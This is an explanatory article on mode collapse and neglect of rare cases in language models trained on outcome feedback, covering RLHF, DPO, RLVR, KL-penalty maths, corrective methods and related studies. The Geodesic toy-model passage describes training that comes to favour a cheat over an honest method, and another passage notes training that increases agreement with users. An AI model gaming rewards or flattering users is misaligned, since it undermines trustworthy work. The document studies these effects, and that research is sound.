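# Mode collapse and neglect of rare cases in language models trained on outcome feedback

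## What outcome feedback is and what can be lost under it

Outcome feedback is a training signal for language models that scores only a finished response, or what came of it, and not the steps that led there. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on it heavily. People compare two replies and pick the better one, or a program checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Chatbots often give nearly the same reply however many times they are asked the same question, and since about 2022 researchers have suspected that outcome feedback contributes to this. A related worry is that chatbots treat unusual situations as ordinary. The pattern is easier to establish than its cause, because other stages of training can also narrow a model's replies.

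### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then added other text that might follow such a phrase on a web page, about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, a treaty on plant varieties, and the calendar for 2009.

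Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and takes much less time than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training. The laboratory also published the model as it stood after every stage, which few developers do, so others can see what each stage changed.

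The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts and replies and learns to reproduce the replies token by token. According to Lambert, this mostly teaches format and the basics of following instructions. SFT is not outcome feedback, because the training signal covers every token of a reply that someone else has already written. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that SFT is only as good as its examples, which can be uneven in quality and variety.

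Judging which of two replies is better is often easier than writing a good one, and preference training makes use of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model altered to output a single number. The reward model learns to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher number. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely.

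Left unchecked, the process can drift towards strange text that happens to please the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the standard form:

score = r(x, y) − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

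Here r(x, y) is the reward model's rating of reply y to prompt x, and λ is the price of moving away from the starting model. In their experiments the starting model was the one that came out of SFT; theoretical work often puts the base model in that place. The training pressure, β, is the inverse of λ, so a larger β means a weaker pull back towards the start. Kirk and colleagues set λ at 0.05, which makes β equal to 20. (Many papers, theirs included, give the letter β to the penalty's weight instead, and that turns the scale round.)

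Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out how DPO derives from the same penalised objective. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of opinion to decide the reward. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on its code, and rewards the model if it passes. Ettinger and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and RLVR, in that order, to the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, and measured gains at each stage.

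Outcome feedback can come from approval of a finished reply, as in RLHF and DPO, from a verified answer, as in RLVR, or from later results, such as whether a customer's fault stayed fixed or the user came back the next day. In each case, the score applies to a single reply and doesn't show whether the model's other replies to the same question would have been identical. If training averages the scores over the situations users bring, a situation that turns up once in ten thousand conversations gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. The KL penalty reduces both effects, and the formula for the optimal policy shows exactly how much.

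### Same answer every time, or the usual answer at the wrong time

In mode collapse, a model's responses to one prompt concentrate on one or a few kinds, though other good responses exist. A mode, in statistics, is a peak of a distribution. Jokes are the familiar example. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the "infamous observation" that ChatGPT could not produce more than a handful of them. Thousands of passable jokes exist, but a user who asked for twenty got the same few again.

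Tail neglect is a different failure, in which a model gives its usual response to a tail case, a rare situation that needs a different one. Suppose someone asks how long to boil potatoes and mentions living in La Paz, at about 3,600 metres. Water boils there at roughly 88 °C, so potatoes take much longer to cook. A model that gives the usual cooking time has neglected the tail case, though its answer would suit nearly everyone else who asks.

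A model can have either fault without the other. If it gives the user in La Paz the same correctly lengthened cooking time at every attempt, its answers do not vary, but they do account for the altitude. Another model might suggest a new recipe each time and get every cooking time wrong because all of them are for sea level. The two faults may well be connected, since a model that has lost its rarer replies may have lost the one that a rare case requires. But counting distinct replies to an ordinary prompt does not test for that connection.

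Narrowing is not always a loss. A weak model asked for 17 × 24 a hundred times may give a dozen different answers. After good training it gives 408 every time, and the only answers lost are wrong ones. Losing variety in wording may also matter little. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) found that preference training reduced variety of syntax but preserved variety of meaning. That could be a serious defect for a novelist, but it is probably harmless for someone who wants five different explanations of a tax rule, as long as the model still gives all five.

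### How researchers measure variety

For problems with a checkable answer, the common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Two models that are each right half the time can differ widely in pass@k when k is greater than 1. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50 per cent for every k. If the other has an even chance on every problem at every attempt, its pass@1 is also 50 per cent, but its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Pass@k is therefore useful for finding out whether training has removed solutions that a model could once reach, which average accuracy may not reveal.

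For open-ended text, which has no answer key, researchers measure diversity by semantic distance. A smaller model converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kirk and colleagues used Sentence-BERT for this. They computed the average similarity among 16 replies to the same prompt and subtracted it from 1, so a score near zero means the replies have nearly the same meaning.

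They also applied the same calculation to single replies to many different prompts, which measures something different. Low variety among replies to one prompt is mode collapse in the strict sense. When variety is low across prompts, the model writes similar text whatever the request. This is closer to tail neglect, but measuring it does not test for tail neglect, because replies can differ widely from prompt to prompt and still miss the one detail that mattered.

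When replies fall into recognisable kinds, one can also compute an effective number, the exponential of entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of replies of kind i. If a model gives three kinds of reply equally often, the effective number is 3. If the shares are 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the entropy is about 0.39 and the effective number about 1.5: the variety is that of a model with one and a half equally common kinds, although three exist. Should the model then drop one of the rare kinds altogether, the figure falls to about 1.2. The fall is the same whether the vanished reply was a blunder or the only correct advice for one user in twenty, so the effective number has to go together with some judgement of quality.

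### What a good average can hide

If a problem counts as solved only when all four attempts are correct, the steady model still solves 50 per cent of the problems, while the erratic model solves 6 per cent. Researchers write this stricter measure as pass⁴ to distinguish it from pass@4, which requires only one correct attempt. Pass@4 describes the best a model can do, so someone who asks once and acts on the answer has more reason to care about pass⁴.

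*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured how far apart the two can be. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To pass a family on the strict measure, a model must answer all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

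Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100 per cent on the lenient family measure, which requires one success in four attempts, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models evidently had the ability in nearly every case but did not apply it reliably.

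These failure rates do not generalise to everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues admitted a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the test favours questions already known to cause errors. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and the study did not set out to compare models before and after post-training, so weak image processing may explain more of the gap than the effects of reward do.

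An average score can hide failure on rare cases. If 3 per cent of the questions are rare cases, and a model gets all of them wrong and everything else right, it scores 97 per cent. A model whose only errors are scattered among the ordinary questions gets the same score if those errors make up 3 per cent of all questions. Telling the two models apart requires identifying the rare cases in advance and scoring them separately.

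### A name, a culprit and a correction

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation, where it described a common fault of generative adversarial networks, an older type of model. The pseudonymous researcher janus popularised it for language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared an early OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99 per cent probability on the next token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42.

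Sampling with more randomness did not help. A moderate increase hardly changed the replies, and a large one turned them into nonsense before they became varied. If janus edited a sentence in the middle of a reply, the model usually adapted to the change and then returned to the same ending. But the collapse depended on the prompt. When the request was written as a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced numbers that were close to evenly spread, so it had not lost the ability to vary its output.

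The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". Janus later withdrew that part, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002 at all. OpenAI's website had said only that such models learned from the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. The correction removed the supposed cause but left the observations intact. Janus noted with some embarrassment having discussed the model for months with dozens of people, none of whom objected. One cannot tell from a finished model's behaviour which stage of training produced it.

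In one second-hand story in the post, the reward is a much more likely cause. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that his colleagues there had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. However a story began, the model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and started a new story about a wedding.

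Kirk and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the blog post lacked. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts, once by SFT alone and once by SFT followed by RLHF. The reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied in both word sequences and meaning. A third measure, based on logical contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also reduced variety across different posts, but much less.

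Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries by the SFT model. Variety across posts stayed level or rose on the word-sequence and semantic measures, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss of variety across posts. They also strengthened the KL penalty, expecting this to restore variety. Quality fell, as expected, but variety within a prompt fell too.

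Although the RLHF model was less varied than the SFT model, it performed better on both Reddit posts and news articles, with GPT-4 as judge. It had not trained on news articles. In a separate test on following instructions, its advantage was largest on the most unfamiliar requests, which counts against the assumption that less varied models must cope worse with novelty. Initial checks of variety on the instruction-following task found no meaningful difference between the models, possibly because the measures suit short texts and the replies were long.

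Many later papers take a loss of variety under RLHF as given because of this study. But its firm result is for one task, and it compares RLHF only with SFT, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. *Attributing Model Collapse* measured every step of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, in single-token predictions and in whole replies. Settling how much variety each stage removes requires versions of the same model from every stage, which the Olmo 3 releases provide.

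### Chatbots against a web search

The broadest measurement for models that people use comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). It tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT series), released between late 2022 and 2025. The team gave the models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The team then computed the effective number of claims for each model and topic. For comparison, they ran up to 40 Google results per topic through the same procedure.

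Every model offered a narrower range of claims than the search results. The most varied, GPT-5, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic against 3,110 for search, which makes search at least 18.7 per cent more diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured a smaller share of the claims on the web than the models' samples captured of the claims the models produce. The University of Copenhagen's press statement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but the same averages make it about 16 per cent less varied.

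Answers became more varied over roughly three years in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This contradicts the common assumption that chatbots are growing steadily more alike. Models produced considerably more varied claims when they could consult retrieved web pages than when they worked from memory, and small models produced more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more, in which case part of the narrowness would come from pretraining and not from feedback.

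All 27 models had already been instruction-tuned. Without base models for comparison, we cannot tell how much variety post-training removed, or whether newer post-training methods account for the recent improvement. The topics also had to have a reasonably developed Wikipedia article, so the study did not test obscure subjects, where neglect of rare cases would be most likely to appear.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, examined frontier models in two domains where questions have many valid answers, and found that the models often repeated a small set of standard ones.

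## Why maximising average reward favours the common answer

The RLHF objective, average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution, so one can work out how a perfectly trained model would behave without training anything. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one. For a prompt x, the best possible π is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

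where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reply's final probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled.

The KL term is the average of log π − log π₀ over π's replies, and combining it with the reward turns the objective into (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* maximises the objective. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, this kind of training therefore amounts to copying a target distribution. If the target is narrow, better training makes the model narrower.

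### From a 60 per cent majority to 98 per cent of replies

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks A is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). For that to equal 0.6, exp(r_A − r_B) must be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap r_A − r_B is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the power β.

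If the starting model wrote both replies equally often, A's share after training is 60 per cent at β = 1, which happens to equal the share of raters who prefer A. At β = 10 it is about 98 per cent. At β = 20, the setting in the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, it would be 99.97 per cent if their rewards were in the same units. Users would then almost never see B, although four raters in ten prefer it.

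The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote A only one time in ten, A's share would be 14 per cent at β = 1, 50 per cent at about β = 5.4 and 86 per cent at β = 10. "The common answer" can therefore mean the one the starting model favours or the one most raters favour. When these differ, a low β favours the first and a high β favours the second. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, in general, two replies end up equally likely when β times their reward gap equals the gap between their starting log-probabilities. In a simulation with two good regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, they predicted a switch from the region the starting model favoured to the higher-reward one at β ≈ 7.6, and the switch occurred between β = 6.7 and β = 10.

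*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every reply that had some under the starting model, but when β is high, that probability can be too small to matter in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which makes β equal to 1,000. If the starting model gave two replies the same probability and one earns 0.1 more reward, that reply becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. Nobody will draw enough samples to see the lower-reward reply.

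### Correct answers keep their old proportions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The probabilities of any two correct answers are then multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the starting model.

Suppose the starting model solves a problem by the standard correct method 60 per cent of the time and by an unusual correct method 2 per cent of the time, and makes a mistake the other 38 per cent. As β grows and the KL penalty loosens, the mistakes vanish and the two methods approach 60/62 and 2/62, or about 97 and 3 per cent. The unusual method gains slightly, but the standard one remains thirty times as common however loose the penalty becomes.

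The correct answers are as varied at the optimum as they were before training, with an effective number of about 1.15 in both cases. The starting model already strongly favoured one of them. Training narrows the range further if the common answer also earns more reward, as happens when raters prefer familiar text. Similarly, training increases agreement with the user if the starting model's agreeable replies tend to earn more reward than its other replies.

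### Matching the split among raters

On questions of taste, one might want a model to reproduce the split in people's preferences instead of always choosing the most popular answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. With no penalty, a model that maximises reward would always give the majority's choice, even if the majority were 51 per cent. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total disregard of minority preferences "preference collapse".

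The KL penalty only partly prevents this. At β = 1, the trained model's odds between two replies are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds, so they match the raters' odds only when the starting model treated both replies as equally likely. If the starting model gave one reply almost no probability, the raters' preferences have almost no effect. Neither a perfect reward model nor another distance measure from the same family as KL removes this bias inherited from the starting model.

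Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided starting models are by drawing two replies per prompt and comparing their probabilities. With Llama-2-7B, the starting model's preference between the two was very often close to 0 or 100 per cent, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that length is responsible, since a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the reply gets longer. If so, the result is weaker evidence of lopsided opinions than it seems, because a model can express one opinion in millions of wordings and may be evenly split between two views even when it gives two particular replies very different probabilities.

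Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x). The average of this bonus is the entropy of the model's replies, so it directly rewards variety. At the optimum, each reply's probability is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all replies, which matches the raters' split under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to many options. They prove that no other regulariser achieves this, except by adding terms that leave the optimum unchanged. The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. They recommend matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, which excludes arithmetic such as 17 × 24.

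The pure version failed in practice because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and a bonus for variety rewards the model for producing it. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns text a low probability, rose to 2,344 for a small model, OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

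With that change and β = 1, the mismatch between Llama-2-7B's preferences and those of the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Average reply length more than doubled, from 108 to 254. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, but entropy, the paper's measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. A model can evidently agree better with the raters on pairs of replies without becoming more varied overall.

### A different penalty or a different reward

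The KL divergence is not symmetrical, and many researchers have hoped that reversing it would preserve variety. The usual "reverse" penalty averages over the replies that the trained model writes, so it does not directly penalise the model for ceasing to write a particular reply. The "forward" penalty averages over the starting model's replies and penalises the trained model for giving them too little probability. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

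GX-Chen and colleagues show that these labels mislead when the divergence is a penalty on reward. With the forward penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = (1/β) · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Replies with equal rewards still keep their starting ratio, so the unusual correct method above stays thirty times rarer than the standard one. As β grows, Λ moves closer to the top reward and nearly all the probability goes to the best-paid replies.

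The two penalties do differ at moderate pressure. In the 60/40 example with an even start and β = 10, the forward penalty gives A about 89 per cent instead of 98, so B remains a visible minority. At β = 1,000, even the forward penalty leaves B only about one reply in 800. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way of preserving variety under RLVR. The arithmetic supports the idea that they can help when rewards are unequal, but switching from reverse to forward KL does not change the optimum when answers earn equal rewards.

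GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, takes all replies above some quality threshold and finds the one that the starting model considers most likely, the anchor. Every other good reply then receives the anchor's reward plus a supplement:

supplement = (1/β) · (log π₀(anchor) − log π₀(reply))

The supplement exactly cancels the reply's initial disadvantage, so all good replies have the same probability in the target. In the example with two correct methods, the unusual one needs extra reward of (1/β) · ln 30, which is 0.17 at β = 20. A change this small can matter because the optimum depends exponentially on reward.

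Researchers tested MARA by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on chat prompts and counting the distinct kinds of reply among ten attempts. The untrained version averaged 4.01, two standard algorithms produced 3.96 and 3.88, and MARA produced 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the 4.62 looks like a real gain. Semantic distance, which measures variety of meaning, fell under every method, including MARA. MARA also depends on its threshold, since any bad reply that scores above it gets the same boost as a rare good one.

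### How the leader pulls ahead

An optimum describes where training should end, but a model can lose variety on the way there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the route. They drop the penalty and consider one prompt with a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If training moves steadily uphill on average reward, the score of outcome i rises at the rate pᵢ · aᵢ, where pᵢ is its current probability and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The log-odds between two outcomes therefore change at the rate

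pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

The probabilities appear in this formula because the model learns only from what it samples, so an outcome that comes up twice as often gets twice as many updates. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, so the one that starts out more probable gains more probability than the other.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, shows the effect in a toy model with three possible actions, two of them equally good and one worse. Whichever good action starts out more likely comes to dominate. The effect depends on the worse action, because if every action earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the action probabilities would not change.

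The equation in Sinha and colleagues' paper implies that collapse is inevitable, as they say, but that the divergence eventually becomes slower than the exponential rate they describe. If the two good outcomes start at 30 and 20 per cent and a useless one at 50, the odds between the good ones rise from 3:2 to nearly 5:1 by the time training has cut the useless outcome to 1 per cent, and to close to 40:1 by the time it is down to 0.01 per cent. The divergence slows as failures disappear, because the advantage of a good outcome shrinks with them, and eventually the odds grow only with the square root of training time.

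Once the failures have gone, 40:1 and 3:2 splits both earn the maximum average reward. The drift towards the common answer comes from the combination of reward, softmax and step rule. If each score moved by its advantage alone, without the factor pᵢ, equally good outcomes would keep their ratio. The theorem also applies only when the objective is average reward alone. Adding a KL penalty gives the objective a single optimum, which preserves the starting ratio between equally good outcomes.

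Chance can also determine which action the model ends up favouring. When Geodesic gave the two good actions equal starting probabilities and trained on small samples, some runs ended with one action and some with the other. Small batches and large steps made the runs differ more. In another variant, an honest method solved 80 per cent of tasks and a cheat solved all of them. If the cheat was rare at the start, the model first learned the honest method and came to favour the cheat only after much more training. A rare response that is better without cheating would be delayed in the same way. Geodesic cautions that toy models do not prove any of this for language models.

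Sinha and colleagues propose correcting this by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. A rare success then counts for more each time it occurs, which cancels the effect of its lower frequency. The probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards, so two equally good outcomes end up equally likely, whatever their starting probabilities. In practice, the algorithm samples a group of replies, counts how often each outcome occurs and divides each reward by that frequency, with a floor on the divisor to prevent extreme weights.

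They tested this with Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained models found. GRPO, the comparison method, is a widely used algorithm that scores each reply against others in its group.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
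| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the setting suits the method because a program can tell when two causal graphs are the same. Deciding whether two pieces of advice amount to the same outcome is much harder. Group size also matters. With only four replies per group, the causal score was 17.6 per cent, barely better than ordinary GRPO. A rare solution that never appears in a group gets no boost. For rewards learned from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between them, so they have no natural zero. "In proportion to reward" therefore has no clear meaning for RLHF without a further choice of scale.

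### Where real training departs from the formula

GX-Chen and colleagues compared the theory with a simple experiment. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for any valid answer. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not change. Of the ordinary runs that learned the task, all but one ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of these settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, and the rest on 2.

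A starting model that strongly favoured 1 could explain only the runs that ended on 1, because no setting of β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers end up more likely. Chance in early sampling, amplified in the way Geodesic describes, is a better explanation. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split.

The summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues also conflicts with the formula. A stronger KL penalty should have pulled the model back towards its more varied starting point, but its outputs for the same prompt became less varied. Whatever the cause, the trained models cannot have been at the optimum.

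Researchers disagree about which part of training causes mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the target is narrow. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning approximates its target badly, concentrating on some high-probability regions and neglecting others. The number experiment suggests that both can happen. A better reward fixes a narrow target but may not stop training from covering only part of a broad one.

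The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. In the ideal case the formula describes, each prompt gets its own best distribution, however rarely it occurs. Mode collapse can occur even then, but neglect of rare cases must have another cause. Training may end before the model has learned the rare case, or what it learns from common cases may affect how it handles rare ones. The model may also be unable to tell a rare case from an ordinary one, in which case it needs a single policy for both, and the best policy depends heavily on how often each occurs.

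### One thousand consultations

Suppose a medical chatbot handles 1,000 consultations, of which 10 are emergencies with unremarkable symptoms. Policy A reassures everyone. It scores 1 on the 990 ordinary cases and 0 on the emergencies, an average of 0.990. Policy B refers 50 people to a doctor, including all 10 emergencies. The 40 needless referrals score 0.7 each because of the cost and worry they cause, and the other 960 consultations score 1, so B averages 0.988. Training to maximise average reward would favour A, even though A misses every emergency.

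Finance has a standard measure for such cases, conditional value at risk (CVaR). At risk level α, it is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Here the worst 1 per cent is 10 consultations, which average 0 under A and 0.7 under B. The result depends heavily on the risk level, as shown in the table, which also includes a third policy that refers everyone.

| Policy | Average | Mean of worst 1% | Mean of worst 5% |
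|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassure everyone | 0.990 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B: refer 50 people | 0.988 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Refer everyone | 0.703 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B scores higher than A only when α is below about 3.3 per cent. Above that, the 10 disasters are averaged with so many good outcomes that A scores higher again. Choosing α well therefore requires a rough idea of how rare the tail cases are. At 1 per cent, CVaR also gives B the same score as referring everyone, although referring everyone sends 950 more people to the doctor unnecessarily. A sensible objective would also have to give some weight to the overall average.

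Maximising the average is reasonable when the scores reflect what is at stake. A has the higher average here because missing an emergency loses only 1 point, about as much as three or four needless referrals. If a missed emergency scored below −0.2, B would have the higher average. But a pass-or-fail mark cannot go below zero, and a star rating is not much better at reflecting how serious a death is.

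### Training on the worst outcomes

Chaudhary and colleagues brought CVaR into language model training in 2024, under the name risk-averse RLHF. As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, the algorithm samples replies, ranks them by reward after deducting the KL penalty, and updates the model on the low-scoring ones. The aim is to prevent rare but severely harmful replies, which many harmless ones can offset in the average reward.

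The method has a fixed risk level. A developer who wants caution in medical advice and more freedom in creative writing has to train and store a model for each. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an additional input, so that users can adjust it afterwards. Instead of ranking replies, they use an equivalent definition of CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = maximum over η of [η − (1/α) · average of max(η − Z, 0)]

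Here Z is a reply's score and η is a threshold, and only replies that score below η incur a deduction. A second network learns to predict the right threshold for each prompt and risk level α. A small gating network uses α to mix several sets of adjustments to the main model's weights. This controlled risk more reliably than stating the risk level in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that a single model trained on several risk levels performed about as well as separate models trained on one level each. It also responded sensibly to levels not used in training. They prove that the error at such a level is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the error at the trained levels, h is the widest gap between them and L is a constant that depends on the problem.

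This approach is more complex and uses data less efficiently. At α = 0.01, only about one sampled reply in a hundred falls below the correct threshold, and its deduction is multiplied by a hundred, so estimates are noisy unless the samples are large. Liu and colleagues also warn that too much caution can make a model less helpful and less varied in low-risk uses.

Both methods select the worst replies to each prompt and then average over prompts, so they do not address the consultation example. A and B each give a patient one fixed reply, which leaves no worse reply to select. The objective then reduces to the ordinary average, and A still scores higher, at 0.990 against 0.988. To favour B, training would have to select the worst 1 per cent across all consultations rather than within each one.

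Even that would depend on the scoring. If the raters see only the conversation, and the 10 emergencies look like ordinary complaints to them too, they will give all 1,000 reassurances full marks. Policy A then scores a perfect 1 on the average and on every version of CVaR, while Policy B loses points for its referrals.

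## Preference for familiar text, and whether rarer answers survive training

When two correct answers earn the same reward, an ideally trained model keeps the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. But people who compare chatbot replies seldom reward two good answers equally, partly because they prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They take the idea from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to take in. Raters would then prefer a stock joke to an unusual one that is just as funny, and training would make the unusual joke even rarer.

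A better prompt may be enough to bring back the unusual joke, but only if training has not destroyed the model's ability to tell it. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover lost answers by prompting alone. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models hard towards one side of a disagreement and then asked them for the other side.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows the replies

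The probability that a base model gives to a reply is a rough measure of how ordinary the reply is. Zhang and colleagues use this to split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of reply y, π₀ is the base model, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(β · r_true(x, y)), with γ = 1 + αβ

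(They write the exponent as 1 + α/β because their β is the weight of the KL penalty.) If raters have no preference for familiar text, α is 0 and the formula is the ordinary one. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. At γ = 3 the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent, and the effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9. At γ = 10 the first joke's share exceeds 99 per cent. The raters' preference for familiar text favours that joke because it was already the most common, even though nobody thinks it is the best.

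A more accurate reward model would not help. One that captured raters' preferences perfectly could also capture their preference for familiar text (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

### Evidence that raters have the bias

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the reply with the higher probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical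 adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

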